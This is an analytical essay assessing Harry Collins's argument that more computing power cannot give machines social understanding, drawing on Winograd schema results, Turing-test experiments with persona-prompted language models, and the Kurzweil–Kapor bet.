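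Larger games have been harder to interpret. In South Africa, Collins and his colleagues found that white people understood Black people much better than Black people understood white people, although other researchers had argued for the opposite in the United States. Immersion might explain the result, since white South Africans are a small minority, but it could equally have explained the opposite, since many Black South Africans have worked for white employers. The theory can fit either outcome unless somebody measures immersion separately.

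### Six levels of AI

Collins uses repair to sort AI systems, real and imaginary, into six levels. He introduced the levels in his 2018 book and set them out again in the 2021 paper.

| Level | Collins's name for it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| I | Engineered intelligence | Controls a device, as in a thermostat, a washing machine or a power station |
| II | Asymmetrical prostheses | Does a job that a person used to do, while people repair its failings |
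| III | Symmetrical culture-consumers | Repairs people's speech as well as they repair its output |
| IV | Humanity-challenging culture-consumers | Does the same by broadly the same process as a human mind |
| V | Autonomous human-like society | A group of machines that develops a human-like culture of its own |
| VI | Autonomous alien society | A group of machines with a culture unlike any human one |

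Collins accepts that the line between Levels I and II is vague. He puts Siri and Alexa at the top of Level II. At Level III, how the machine works inside is irrelevant, and it may not need a human-like body, because an individual can learn from talk. He thinks bodies become necessary at Level V, since machines that couldn't play any sport could not keep up a sporting culture of their own. Fears that computers will take over seem to him to be about Level V. But the levels rank social understanding, not danger, and he notes that Level I machines already control missile launchers and could destroy people by accident.

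Collins thinks the large step is from Level II to Level III. A Level II machine can be useful even if it misses the context entirely, because its users supply the context. At Level III the machine has to do this itself, for any topic and any group of people, including topics that didn't exist when its developers built it. Spell-checkers and predictive text already attempt some repair, but Collins calls them "clunky toys".

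Collins also doubts that engineers can give a machine social understanding by adding knowledge piece by piece. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI* that developers should combine deep learning with a large store of explicit common sense. Collins replied that this would give the machine a caricature of one culture, that of the scientific West. A child can grow up in any society and learn to see the world as its members do, and he thinks a Level III machine would need the same flexibility. It could have only a few simple built-in abilities, such as recognising basic shapes, and would have to learn nearly everything else.

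This is a good argument against hand-written common sense, but it doesn't show that the step is too large for machines that learn. Collins said in 2021 that the best systems were already "nuzzling the boundary". In the interview with Richards, published by BCS, a British computing society, he still thought current methods would not reach Level III.

### Whether rounding takes membership or only knowledge

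A programmer can add a rule that rounds people's heights to the nearest centimetre, so that a calculator converts 69 inches to 175, seemingly without any social understanding. That rule doesn't help a carpenter who is converting the length of a 69-inch shelf and wants 175.3. The general rule taught in science lessons, to keep only as many significant figures as the measurement has, turns 69 inches into 180 centimetres, which is too rough for a height.

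Collins would say that no list of such rules can be complete. He accepts that any single example is easy to fix once somebody points it out, but people keep producing new ones. This argument is convincing against a programmer who writes rules by hand. But a system that learns from millions of examples doesn't need a complete list, and may pick up how people round numbers without anyone stating a rule.

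A group decides what counts as correct, but outsiders may still be able to find out what it decided. Currency traders, for example, decide the exchange rate, and any tourist can look it up. Collins can answer that nobody publishes the conventions of small talk. The strength of that answer depends on how much of what a group knows shows up in records of what its members say, which may differ from one convention to another. *Introduction* (2014), a book chapter on tacit knowledge, suggests that Collins wants to keep the idea of collective knowledge without the French sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea of a collective consciousness. But if there is no group mind, the knowledge must be in people's heads, habits and records, and a machine can learn from at least the records.

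Collins conceded part of this in the 2021 paper. He describes the racism and sexism that programs pick up from internet text as a triumph for deep learning, because picking it up shows "a capacity for socialisation". A program that can absorb a society's prejudices from text can presumably absorb some of that society's manners too.

The physics tests give some support to each side. The astronomer who did best had relied on knowledge about the field, gained from seminars, papers read for committees and popular articles. The astronomers averaged 19 and Collins 25, so immersion apparently taught him something that their reading and listening had not. But he had also spent far more time on the subject, and the astronomers might have matched him with more reading.

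Collins made one of his own mistakes because he was no longer mixing with physicists. Asked why a future detector should go underground, he cited changes in air density caused by wind. Physicists had believed this ten years earlier, but had since decided that ripples in the ground mattered more. The newer view was in a 2011 paper, though, and Collins thought a short conversation would have brought him up to date on all such points. He could therefore have got the information without belonging to the group, although membership had been a convenient way to get it.

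Collins had also lost his sense of whom to take seriously, and he found this much harder to recover. He says it takes years among the people concerned to learn. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to the gravitational waves he claimed to have detected years before. Collins asked around and found he was the only person who had read it. The paper looked respectable, but Weber's reputation had fallen so low that physicists ignored it. In 2015 the software that screens submissions to a large online archive of physics papers still let it through. When Collins went through 104 emails about the first detection of gravitational waves in 2015, he knew only 20 of the 45 senders even roughly, and often couldn't tell how much weight to give a message.

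A machine could learn that Weber's paper was worthless if somebody wrote down why. But physicists who ignore a paper leave little evidence, and a lack of citations could equally mean that the paper is new or dull. Collins's case for membership is much stronger here than with the calculator, because the knowledge is in conversations that mostly go unrecorded.

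## Why Collins doubts that computing power can supply social understanding

If physicists learn whom to take seriously only by spending years among other physicists, a faster computer won't obviously help a machine to learn it. Collins's case against premise 3, that the abilities machines gain from computing power include social understanding, is a general version of this point. It has four steps:

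1. Human intelligence is collective. The language, judgements and conventions that make up social understanding belong to societies and not to single brains.
2. Individuals acquire it through socialisation, by living or talking with members of a society.
3. More computing power increases how much one machine can process, but doesn't make the machine a member of any society.
4. More computing power alone therefore doesn't give a machine social understanding.

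To reach its conclusion, the argument must also assume that a machine can get social understanding only by joining a society. Step 2 is about how people get it, and machines often do a job differently from people.

### What a brain needs besides capacity

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, compares a person to a thermometer. The language a child speaks depends on the surrounding society, just as a thermometer's reading depends on the liquid around it. He thinks most of what a brain does is extract knowledge from the groups its owner belongs to.

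Collins's evidence includes cases in which either a human brain or human company is missing. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal abilities, although they have human brains. Collins (2020) points out in *Interactional Imogen* that many cats and dogs live in families much as babies do, but none has come close to learning human language or manners. Researchers have also raised chimpanzees among people to teach them to communicate.

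| Case | Human brain | Life among people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary child | Yes | Yes | Fluent language, local customs |
| Feral child | Yes | No | Abilities don't develop normally |
| Pet cat or dog | No | Yes | No grasp of human language or culture |
| Chimpanzee raised by people | No | Yes | Very limited communication |

These cases support step 2, but they also give computing power a larger role than step 3 suggests. Collins attributes the animals' failure to the capacity or structure of their brains, since they had excellent opportunities to learn. He failed similarly when he tried to pick up the theory of amorphous semiconductors from the physicists who worked on it. If being among people teaches so little without capacity, a machine needs capacity too, and computing power may supply some of it. Nobody knows whether a dog mainly lacks capacity or the right structure, and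 more computing power might give a machine only the former.

### The two drawings of Kurzweil's brain

Collins told BCS that two drawings sum up the whole argument of *Artifictional Intelligence*. The first is a cartoon of a person called Sam, whose brain works as Kurzweil thinks all brains do, through a hierarchy of pattern recognisers that each respond to one pattern. When Sam looks at a cricket bat, the lowest recognisers respond to edges, higher ones to shapes, and still higher ones to whole objects. Signals also travel downwards, so the higher recognisers' predictions affect what Sam sees. People who know about brains had told Collins that this model was far too simple, but he didn't mind.

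The second drawing adds a top layer made up of the pattern recognisers in the brains of everyone in Sam's social groups. Collins thinks Sam's notion of a cricket bat must come from this layer. In a society without cricket, nothing in the top layer matches the object in front of Sam, so he rejects the idea that it is a bat and sees something else.

The second drawing makes step 3 clearer. Doubling Sam's computing power would give him more or faster recognisers of his own, but it wouldn't change the layer above because that layer is made up of other people. A supercomputer with the same design and no link to a cricketing society would have no notion of a cricket bat either.

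The drawing doesn't specify what the link has to consist of. Sam learns about cricket bats by hearing what people say, reading what they write and watching what they do, not through a physical connection between their neurons and his. After a while he recognises bats without help, and he would still know one if he moved to a country without cricket. The concept came from society, but Sam now has a working copy in his head. Kurzweil's plan was to scan brains, and a scan of an adult brain would presumably capture a good deal of its owner's culture.

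Collins could answer that the copy would go out of date, as he did when he stopped going to physics meetings. But that only shows that the copy would need continued contact with people. In the 2020 paper, he allows that a machine that mimicked the human brain could, in principle, be socialised into any human society through conversation alone. He and Kurzweil therefore disagree less about copied brains than the drawings suggest, and mainly about whether the copy would still need socialising.

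Another question is whether only people can belong to the top layer. In *Keeping the Collectivity in Mind?*, Collins, Clark and Shrager discuss the philosopher Andy Clark's idea that a person's mind extends into notebooks, tools and other aids. Collins accepts the idea but thinks the relationship between people and these aids is lopsided, so that a self is more than the sum of its parts. Even so, if a notebook can be part of a mind, a machine that has processed a society's writings may already have some of the top layer.

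### Brute force and the singularity

Collins told BCS that Deep Blue beat Kasparov by brute force, and that IBM's Watson beat the champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in the same way. He thought Watson was "pretty impressive" but not humanlike.

The description fits Deep Blue well. The philosopher John Searle explained its method in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. The machine examined 200 million positions a second and usually looked about twelve turns ahead. It scored each final position on roughly 8,000 factors, such as lost pieces and freedom of movement, then worked backwards to choose a move. A good human player might consider a few hundred positions.

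But computer chess also shows how critics can underestimate computing power. Dreyfus predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially and computers could never search them all. In fact, looking only a little further ahead was enough to win, which Collins says surprised everyone. He defends Dreyfus's prediction as based on what people knew at the time. Collins could be wrong in the same way, since nobody can say in advance which abilities computers will gain from somewhat more calculation.

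Collins doubts that computing power can supply social understanding because a machine can't learn it the way it learns chess. Chess has fixed rules and a fixed end, so a machine can play millions of games against itself and learn from the results without any contact with people. It can't learn this way whether a joke at a funeral was in good taste, because that depends on the mourners. This argument is better than his complaint about brute force, which fits badly with his own view that the inner workings of a Level III machine are irrelevant. If they are irrelevant, a machine that achieved social understanding through brute force would still have it.

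Collins is also sceptical about the singularity. He accepts that computers might build cleverer computers, but sees no reason to think that they would become cleverer than people. He told BCS that nobody knows how to build a machine with a human sensitivity to context, because nobody knows how people do it. That reasoning doesn't follow, since engineers built networks that recognise faces without first working out how people recognise them. A machine may acquire an ability that nobody understands, though it is hard to predict when.

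Collins thinks the fear that clever machines will want power comes from James Bond films. He says machines might turn out as calm and contemplative as the monks of Tibet, depending on what people teach them. In 2021 he still thought it was probably sensible not to try to build a Level V society of machines, in case it developed in a way people would regret.

### Whether Collins thinks it is impossible

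Step 4 could mean that no amount of computing power will ever be enough, or only that nobody has shown that it will. Some of Collins's remarks sound like the first. He told BCS that AI wouldn't reach Level III by current means, though he qualified this with "I don't think". But in the 2021 paper he wrote that deep learning researchers might get there "through a huge increase in artificial brain capacity, maybe not". He thought that better and better hierarchies of pattern recognisers were the most promising route, but warned that this was outside his expertise. He said he would be "delighted" if a machine did reach Level III, and mentioned that some people who understood the test's difficulty still expected a machine to pass it fairly soon.

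His considered view is therefore the weaker one. He is confident that a machine must be capable of socialisation to have human-like intelligence, but according to the 2020 paper, it is an "open question" whether engineers can build an artificial brain with that capacity.

Collins explained in 2024 why he sometimes sounds more certain. He thinks outside critics should act as a "red team" and say that developers will "never" succeed at something without solving a particular problem, because everyone learns something if the critics turn out to be wrong. This is a sensible way to get developers to explain themselves, but it makes his "never" a poor guide to what will happen. For forecasting, his argument is most useful as a demand for evidence. People who rely on premise 3 need to show that social understanding grows with computing power, which a chart of computing power alone can't do. Collins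 also needs evidence for his assumption that social understanding can come only from being a member of a society.

### Searle's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Searle's objection is easy to confuse with Collins's because Searle and Collins both grant the growth in computing power that Kurzweil predicts. In the 1999 review, Searle assumed that computers would do everything Kurzweil expected, but he still thought that more computing power would bring people "not one bit closer" to a conscious machine.

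Searle's main argument is the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a book of instructions. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the book to work out which symbols to pass back. If the instructions are good enough, his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer, too, only follows instructions for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. He added that nobody expects a computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza. He had no objection in principle to an artificial brain, provided that it reproduced whatever causes consciousness in real brains.

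Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1999. He argued that the man is only the central processor, and that the understanding is in the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do", he wrote. He also thought the story contradicted itself, because a competent questioner would quickly expose anything that didn't really understand the language. He argued that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest a pizza, and he wanted to build the equivalent for a brain.

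Searle answered that if the man can't get from the symbols to their meaning, neither can the whole system. He also thought that Kurzweil's description of such a brain as "functionally equivalent" could mean two things. A pocket calculator is equivalent to a person in the answers it gives, but it doesn't have the conscious thoughts that go with doing arithmetic.

Kurzweil's point about the whole system is a good one, but neither he nor Searle could settle the matter by experiment, because Searle didn't count behaviour as evidence of consciousness. Collins counts behaviour as evidence of intelligence, so if a machine passed a demanding Turing test, in which skilled judges with ample time probe its grasp of context, he would say that it had human-like intelligence, whether or not it was conscious. On this point he is closer to Kurzweil than to Searle. His work also gives a reason to doubt that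 anyone could write the Chinese Room's rulebook, since Chinese would keep changing after the book was finished.

Searle's objection matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to live on as software, but much less to a forecast of what machines will be able to do. A forecast that machines will do every job could be right even if they understood nothing.

### Bodies and built-in knowledge

Dreyfus objected that computers have no bodies. Collins (2004) replied in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* that a language depends on the bodies of its speakers as a group, but not on the body of each learner. This is why he had sided with Lenat in the dispute about Madeleine, who became fluent despite severe disabilities.

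The philosopher Evan Selinger thought that Collins had understated how much bodily experience goes into learning a first language. In Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007), *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, he challenged Collins to show how an entity without a body could become fluent. Collins conceded that his evidence proved less than he had thought, but argued that Selinger required only a "vestigial" body. He wanted researchers to find out how the ability to become socialised changes as the body is reduced. Dreyfus thought that both men had a point, but that Collins was still missing the importance of bodily engagement.

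By 2020 Collins had decided that he had supported Lenat too hastily. Madeleine's brain came from a species whose brains, bodies and speech had evolved together. She could also feel movement and the pull of gravity. A computer has neither advantage, so her success doesn't show that a computer could do the same. Collins still thinks the burden of proof is on those who say a machine needs a body, because they haven't said which senses it could do without.

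Collins may underestimate how much even fluent talk depends on the senses. *Derived embodiment and imaginative capacities in interactional expertise* draws on neuroscience and psychology to argue that competent language use deeply involves a form of bodily experience. If that is right, people who learn about tennis only from conversation still rely on memories of moving and touching things, which a machine trained on text doesn't have.

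Engineers could try to meet Dreyfus's requirement by giving a computer cameras, limbs and a sense of balance. Collins would not find this sufficient, because a robot with an excellent body can still be isolated from society. He does suspect, however, that bodies matter for trust. In his view, knowledge develops only among people who trust one another, and he does not yet see how to make a non-living machine trustworthy.

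Marcus and Davis want to give machines explicit common sense rather than bodies. Collins shares their low opinion of deep learning's common sense, but thinks they treat it as a problem inside one mind. For example, they discuss how a person can see the same picture differently after different hints, but not how whole societies come to see things differently. He expects their remedy to lead to "more and more Band-aids".

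Baum gives an example that favours Marcus and Davis. Collins had used Google Translate to put the cricketing phrase "I field at short leg" into other languages and back. When Baum tried this with Chinese, he got "I am in short leg field". Baum is American and doesn't know what a short leg is, but he could tell that this was wrong because a verb had become a noun. He needed only English grammar to detect the error, not membership of a cricketing society, which is less than Collins requires. However, he didn't know enough to supply the right phrase.

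### Whether language alone is enough

Step 3 treats computing power as if it affected only how fast or how much a machine can calculate. In deep learning, it also affects how much human writing a model can learn from. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in twenty years. The training run of 41 trillion tokens in the earlier example would cover roughly 30 trillion words, about 140,000 times as many. A larger computer doesn't make a model a member of society, but it lets the model learn from far more of what members have said to one another.

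Collins's theory of interactional expertise, that people can come to understand a practice through talk alone, strengthens this objection. He thinks they pick up some of this understanding from the "un-explicated relationship of words and silences" in the way a group talks. A language model also learns from relationships between words that nobody has explained. If talk contains this much practical knowledge, a machine that learns from talk ought to be a better candidate for social understanding than a robot.

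Collins says a learner needs a suitable brain, enough perseverance, a group that talks about what it does, and access to that talk. A machine could also meet several of these conditions. Perseverance is no problem for a computer, and if a group doesn't talk about what it does, people can't learn this way either. Collins's example is that soldiers rarely describe the front line to those who haven't been there, so young people don't learn from them how horrible war is.

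Access is harder, because Collins means taking part in spoken conversation, not just reading transcripts. Someone who talks with physicists can ask a question, misunderstand the answer and be corrected. A model trained on their papers gets only what they chose to write down. It can converse once it is in use, but if its weights don't change, it learns nothing lasting from those conversations. Developers could train it further on them, and more computing power would help, since both the conversations and the training use it.

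In 2024 Collins argued that learning from the internet is not the same as socialisation. Without that difference, his theory of interactional expertise would support the case for language models. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) continues the comparison between how language models gather data and how people build knowledge.

### Baum's doubts and an old survey

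In 2020 Baum thought Collins was probably right that deep learning couldn't master human language, but he doubted that a machine would need to live among people. About a decade earlier, he and two colleagues had asked experts in artificial general intelligence whether such a system would need a physical robot body, a virtual one, or only a way to communicate by text or voice. Most thought text or voice would probably be enough.

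This is weak evidence against Collins. The experts answered before deep learning's main successes, and people who work on general intelligence are likely to be optimistic about it. The question was also about bodies, whereas Collins is mainly concerned with social contact. His book emphasises meeting face to face, so Baum expected him to disagree with the experts. But the 2020 paper accepts that conversation might be enough for a sufficiently human-like artificial brain, so a machine that communicates only by voice could in principle satisfy both Collins and the experts.

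Baum's criticism of the book's sources is more damaging. He found that the book contains little about AI techniques other than deep learning, and that about half of its short bibliography consists of Collins's own work. A critic who knows few of the alternatives can show that one method has a problem, but is poorly placed to judge how hard that problem is to solve. The BPS reviewer, Chris Timms, also thought that sociology alone was too narrow. He complained that Collins left out how intelligence evolved and how it depends on motivation, and that "intelligence" isn't in the index.

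### Work that needs little social judgement

Even if Collins is right, machines can become extremely capable at work that depends little on social judgement. In 2024 he wrote that it was no surprise that computers outdo people in bar examinations, since a machine can read every precedent. He also expected them to threaten human scientists in the parts of chemistry and molecular biology where the work consists of trying huge numbers of variations on accepted procedures.

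Baum questions whether language deserves the special place Collins gives it. Collins emphasises language partly because it sets people apart from other animals, a reason Baum considers less relevant to AI. A machine could be poor at small talk and still design a drug or find a flaw in a bank's software.

Most professions combine both kinds of work. A lawyer has to know the precedents, but also notice when a client is leaving something out. Programming may need less of this judgement, because programmers can often test code by running it. If much of AI research is similar, machines that never reach Level III could still speed it up considerably.

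## What happened to the language tests that Collins proposed

Collins gave readers of his 2018 book several tests of social understanding to try on their phones. In the interview with BCS he called them "disenchantment devices", because he hoped they would stop people being enchanted by machines that only seem intelligent. Machines now do much better on some of these tests, and the results are among the most direct evidence on premise 3.

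### The trophy and the suitcase

One test uses two English sentences that differ by a single word. In "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If the last word is "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. English uses the same pronoun for both, so a translation program's mistake shows up only in a language that distinguishes them, such as French, where *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine.

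| Last word in English | What "it" means | Correct French ending |
|---|---|---|
| big | The trophy | *parce qu'il était trop grand* |
| small | The suitcase | *parce qu'elle était trop petite* |

When Collins tried this, Google Translate used the masculine pronoun both times, so its second French sentence meant that the trophy was too small to fit. Collins attributed the error to the program's lack of knowledge about the social world of trophies and suitcases, which wasn't represented on the internet when somebody invented the example.

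A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used one in his 1972 thesis. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts how Hector Levesque turned the idea into a test of machine understanding in 2010 and published a fuller version with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. Both sentences must sound natural, and people should understand them without noticing any ambiguity. The words alone must not give the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" breaks this rule because pills can't be pregnant, so "they" must mean the women.

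A tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A program that always chooses the nearest noun will be right for one sentence in a pair and wrong for the other, so it should score about 50%, while people score around 95%.

Some schemas depend on social knowledge more than the trophy schema does. In one, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and "he" is either very hurt or very ungrateful. To work out who "he" is, the reader has to know that college is expensive and that people expect thanks for large gifts. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the example might work less well in a country where college is nearly free, which is very close to what Collins means by social understanding.

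### From guesswork to 90 per cent

Programs made almost no progress for years and then improved very quickly. The last column of the table shows how many answers a system would have to know to get its score if it guessed the rest.

| Date | Who took the test | Problems | Accuracy | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six competition entries | 60 similar pronoun problems | 58% | 16% |
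| 2018 | First system above chance on the original set | 285 schema sentences | 57.1% | 14% |
| May 2019 | Kocijan's system | 273 schema sentences | 72.5% | 45% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a language model | 273 schema sentences | 90.1% | 80% |
| | People | Winograd schemas | About 95% | 90% |

The figure for 2018 comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Most of the losing entries in 2016 relied on handwritten knowledge that covered only what the published examples required, and they did no better than chance on new examples. Developers built the 2019 systems by taking language models trained on huge amounts of text and training them further on similar problems.

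OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gives better evidence on whether scale helped, because the company tested eight models that differed mainly in size and gave none of them special training on the schemas. Without seeing any worked examples, the smallest model, with 125 million weights, got about 66% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got about 88%. OpenAI trained them all on the same amount of text, so the largest took about 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest, and accuracy rose by about seven percentage points for each tenfold increase. On WinoGrande, a much larger collection of similar problems, accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

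These figures support premise 3, at least as far as the schemas measure social understanding. The larger models did better even though nobody gave them rules about suitcases or gratitude. But many of the schemas had turned up in GPT-3's training text. OpenAI found that this had made only a small difference to the score, but the problem is worse for newer models. The trophy sentence alone has appeared in hundreds of articles about AI, so a perfect score on the published set would now prove very little. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015, which would make a much fairer test because he had still not published them when the 2022 paper came out.

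### Whether the test was any good

Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom (Davis and Morgenstern) helped create the challenge, concluded that machines had largely beaten it without acquiring common sense. They cited Elazar and colleagues, who attributed the models' success to lenient scoring, clues left in the sentences, and answers leaking from the training data. When Elazar's team corrected for these problems, the models' scores dropped significantly.

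One of the flaws makes little difference to RoBERTa's score. Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved from simple word associations. In one, a storm brings a tree down through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. RoBERTa got 246 of the 273 right. Even if those included all 37 easy ones, it got 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%. This doesn't rule out that subtler clues or leaked answers helped it.

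Collins had two replies when Davis told him about the 90%. The first, which he also makes about rounding heights, was that fixing one example leaves an indefinite number of others unsolved. This describes the hand-written programs of 2016 very well but is much less convincing about GPT-3, which nobody had patched for the schemas. Collins knew that GPT-3 did well on them, but he still thought the success came from "ad hoc engineering solutions". His second reply was more convincing. He cited Gary Marcus and Davis, who had found other simple language problems that GPT-3 got wrong.

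His second reply was that people normally score about 100%, so 90% seemed to him a difference "in quality not quantity". Kocijan and colleagues put the human score at 95%, which would mean getting about 14 of the 273 sentences wrong. RoBERTa got 27 wrong, about twice as many, which is a difference in quantity. Collins would have a better case if the machine's mistakes were ones that no person would make, because people who rely on a translation can't easily guard against mistakes they would never expect. The overall score doesn't show whether RoBERTa's mistakes were of that kind.

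### Cricket in translation

The phrase "I field at short leg" comes from another of Collins's tests, back-translation. It requires no knowledge of a foreign language, because the user only has to check whether the English still means the same thing after the round trip. A cricketer who fields at short leg stands at a particular position close to the batter. Baum reports what Google Translate returned for Collins:

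| Language in between | What came back |
|---|---|
| Hindi | The original phrase |
| Afrikaans | The original phrase |
| French | "I plant with short leg" |
| Chinese | "I'm on short legs" |

Hindi and Afrikaans are spoken in countries where cricket is popular, and Collins takes the results to show that the program depends on a society that already has the practice. But the program had no experience of playing or watching cricket in India either. It got the phrase right because people who play cricket had written enough about it, so the test seems to show a shortage of text more than a need to belong to such a society. The French test is also a little unfair, since a human translator with no established French term might have to keep the English one or add an explanation.

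Baum's own attempt in 2020 also failed. Repeating the test now would require new phrases, because this phrase has appeared in a book and at least one review of it. The test should also include languages with little written text, where the effects of a lack of data would be clearest.

The book also contains examples of text that a machine would have to edit as a person does. A copy editor must correct accidental mistakes and leave deliberate ones alone. For example, in "Pupils often write 'recieve' when they mean 'receive'", the misspelling has to stay or the sentence becomes nonsense. A simple spell-checker would correct it, because it compares each word with a list, regardless of the sentence's purpose. Collins thought that this kind of editing takes repair, and that only a Level III machine could do it properly. His examples are useful for showing where spell-checkers fail, but there is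 no agreed set of passages or scoring rules, so different people's results are hard to compare.

### What makes a Turing test demanding

Collins gives most weight to what he calls the demanding Turing test. As Baum describes it, highly skilled judges ask the machine a wide range of questions over an extended period. Collins wants the questions to depend heavily on social context, and some to be broken or incomplete so that the machine has to repair them. The questions would also include Winograd schemas.

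Public contests have usually been much less demanding than the tests Collins proposed. The best known was the Loebner Prize, an annual competition for chatbots. Collins complained that after each one, somebody would always claim that a machine had passed the Turing test. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that the competition was worth much. In 2014 the promoters of another chatbot, Eugene Goostman, declared that it had passed, but Kocijan and colleagues dismiss it as clearly non-intelligent. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute its odd answers to the boy's age or his English.

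Weak programs can also sometimes pass as human in short conversations. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), people talked with one partner for five minutes and then judged whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people only 67% of the time. They judged ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's own words into questions, to be human 22% of the time.

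### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

The same two researchers then ran a stricter version, closer to Turing's original game. They released the results in 2025 and published an extended version as Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The 284 participants, 126 of them students at the University of California San Diego and the rest recruited online, each played eight rounds.

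The results depended heavily on the instructions given to the machine. Some models were told only that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others also had a persona to play, an introverted young person who knew a lot about internet culture and slang. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, gives the share of rounds in which judges picked each machine as the human:

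| System | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | | 23% |
| GPT-4o | | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 scored well above that, so judges found it more convincingly human than the actual people. Most judges made small talk, and they took typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal manner as signs of a person, although a model can produce all of these on request.

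To see whether judges needed more time, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people and gave them fifteen minutes. GPT-5 with a persona passed as the human 59% of the time. GPT-4.5 had scored higher, but because the two are different models, the difference can't be attributed to the longer conversation. LLaMa is a fairer comparison because it was tested at both lengths, and it scored 56% each time.

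Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, reused 557 pairs of the five-minute conversations to test whether a better judge could have told the human from the machine. The human judges had been right on 55% of the pairs, and on only 40% of those in which the machine had a persona. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI-written text, was right on 89%. It detected differences that people missed, but it works from statistical patterns in the wording, and an unusual pattern doesn't show that the machine failed to understand the situation. Claude Opus 4.6, which can judge what the speakers said, was right on 96% of the pairs when the machine had no persona but only 59% when it had one.

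Even so, this falls well short of the test Collins wanted. The judges were students and paid volunteers with no training in catching machines, and the persona gave the machine a good excuse for short, vague answers, as Goostman's did. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* does report one result that supports Collins. Students at the university did slightly better than the online judges, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life and knew what an outsider was likely to get wrong.

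### Longer tests and expert judges

Other recent tests have lasted longer or used different judges, and their results vary widely.

In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues set no time limit. Judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 97% of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average. This is the clearest failure by a language model, but GPT-4-Turbo was already fairly old. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and several AI systems talked in groups, and the human judges were right 72% of the time. The AI systems wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, an easy clue that has little to do with social understanding.

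A Finnish experiment matters more for Collins's argument because it used the imitation game that he and his colleagues had developed for studying social groups. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, and they registered this prediction in advance. Models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In an earlier imitation game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

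Each of the 36 judges sent questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine. They could ask anything but had to ask at least three questions, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes. Seventeen judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly, and three were too unsure to count either way, so the machine passed.

The judges had trusted colloquial Finnish too much. They cited it as a sign of a human in 23 of their interim judgements, of which two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. Judges who asked about memories, tastes and feelings did slightly better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen note that in earlier games between people, language had been the most reliable way to catch an outsider. Here it misled the judges, because the model had learned enough of how Finns talk without ever having lived in Finland.

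ChatGPT 5.2 had also written its own persona. The researchers described the experiment, asked it for suitable instructions, and added only a requirement that each answer be about as long as the human's. Its instructions included making small mistakes, forgetting details and sometimes answering evasively. Bergen had said that earlier models could appear human but perhaps couldn't work out how to do so. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could work this out, at least when asked.

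Collins could reasonably object to the evasive answers and to the matched lengths, which removed a clue that had helped the judges in the group conversations. The judges also asked only about five questions each, since they spent part of the game answering questions themselves. The result is quite imprecise because there were only 36 games. The judges scored close to chance, but the data are also consistent with a true accuracy of about two thirds.

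At least one test has used specialist judges. *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) reports a small pilot study in which rock climbers questioned ChatGPT-4. It passed as a climber on several subjects and used the slang fluently, but it could not talk convincingly about physical experience, such as fear on the rock. This result is awkward for Collins, who had argued that somebody who never played tennis could learn to talk about it like a player. In his view, a machine shouldn't fail the test because it lacks limbs. A fairer comparison would include a person who has never climbed but has spent years talking with climbers. If that person passed and the machine failed, it would be good evidence that taking part in conversation teaches something that reading does not.

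### The bet on 2029

The Turing test is much closer to what Collins wants, and in 2002 Kurzweil made a public $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass it by 2029. The winnings go to a charity of the winner's choice.

Under the rules they agreed on, each of three judges spends two hours interviewing each of four hidden candidates, one machine and three people, for a total of 24 hours. The machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

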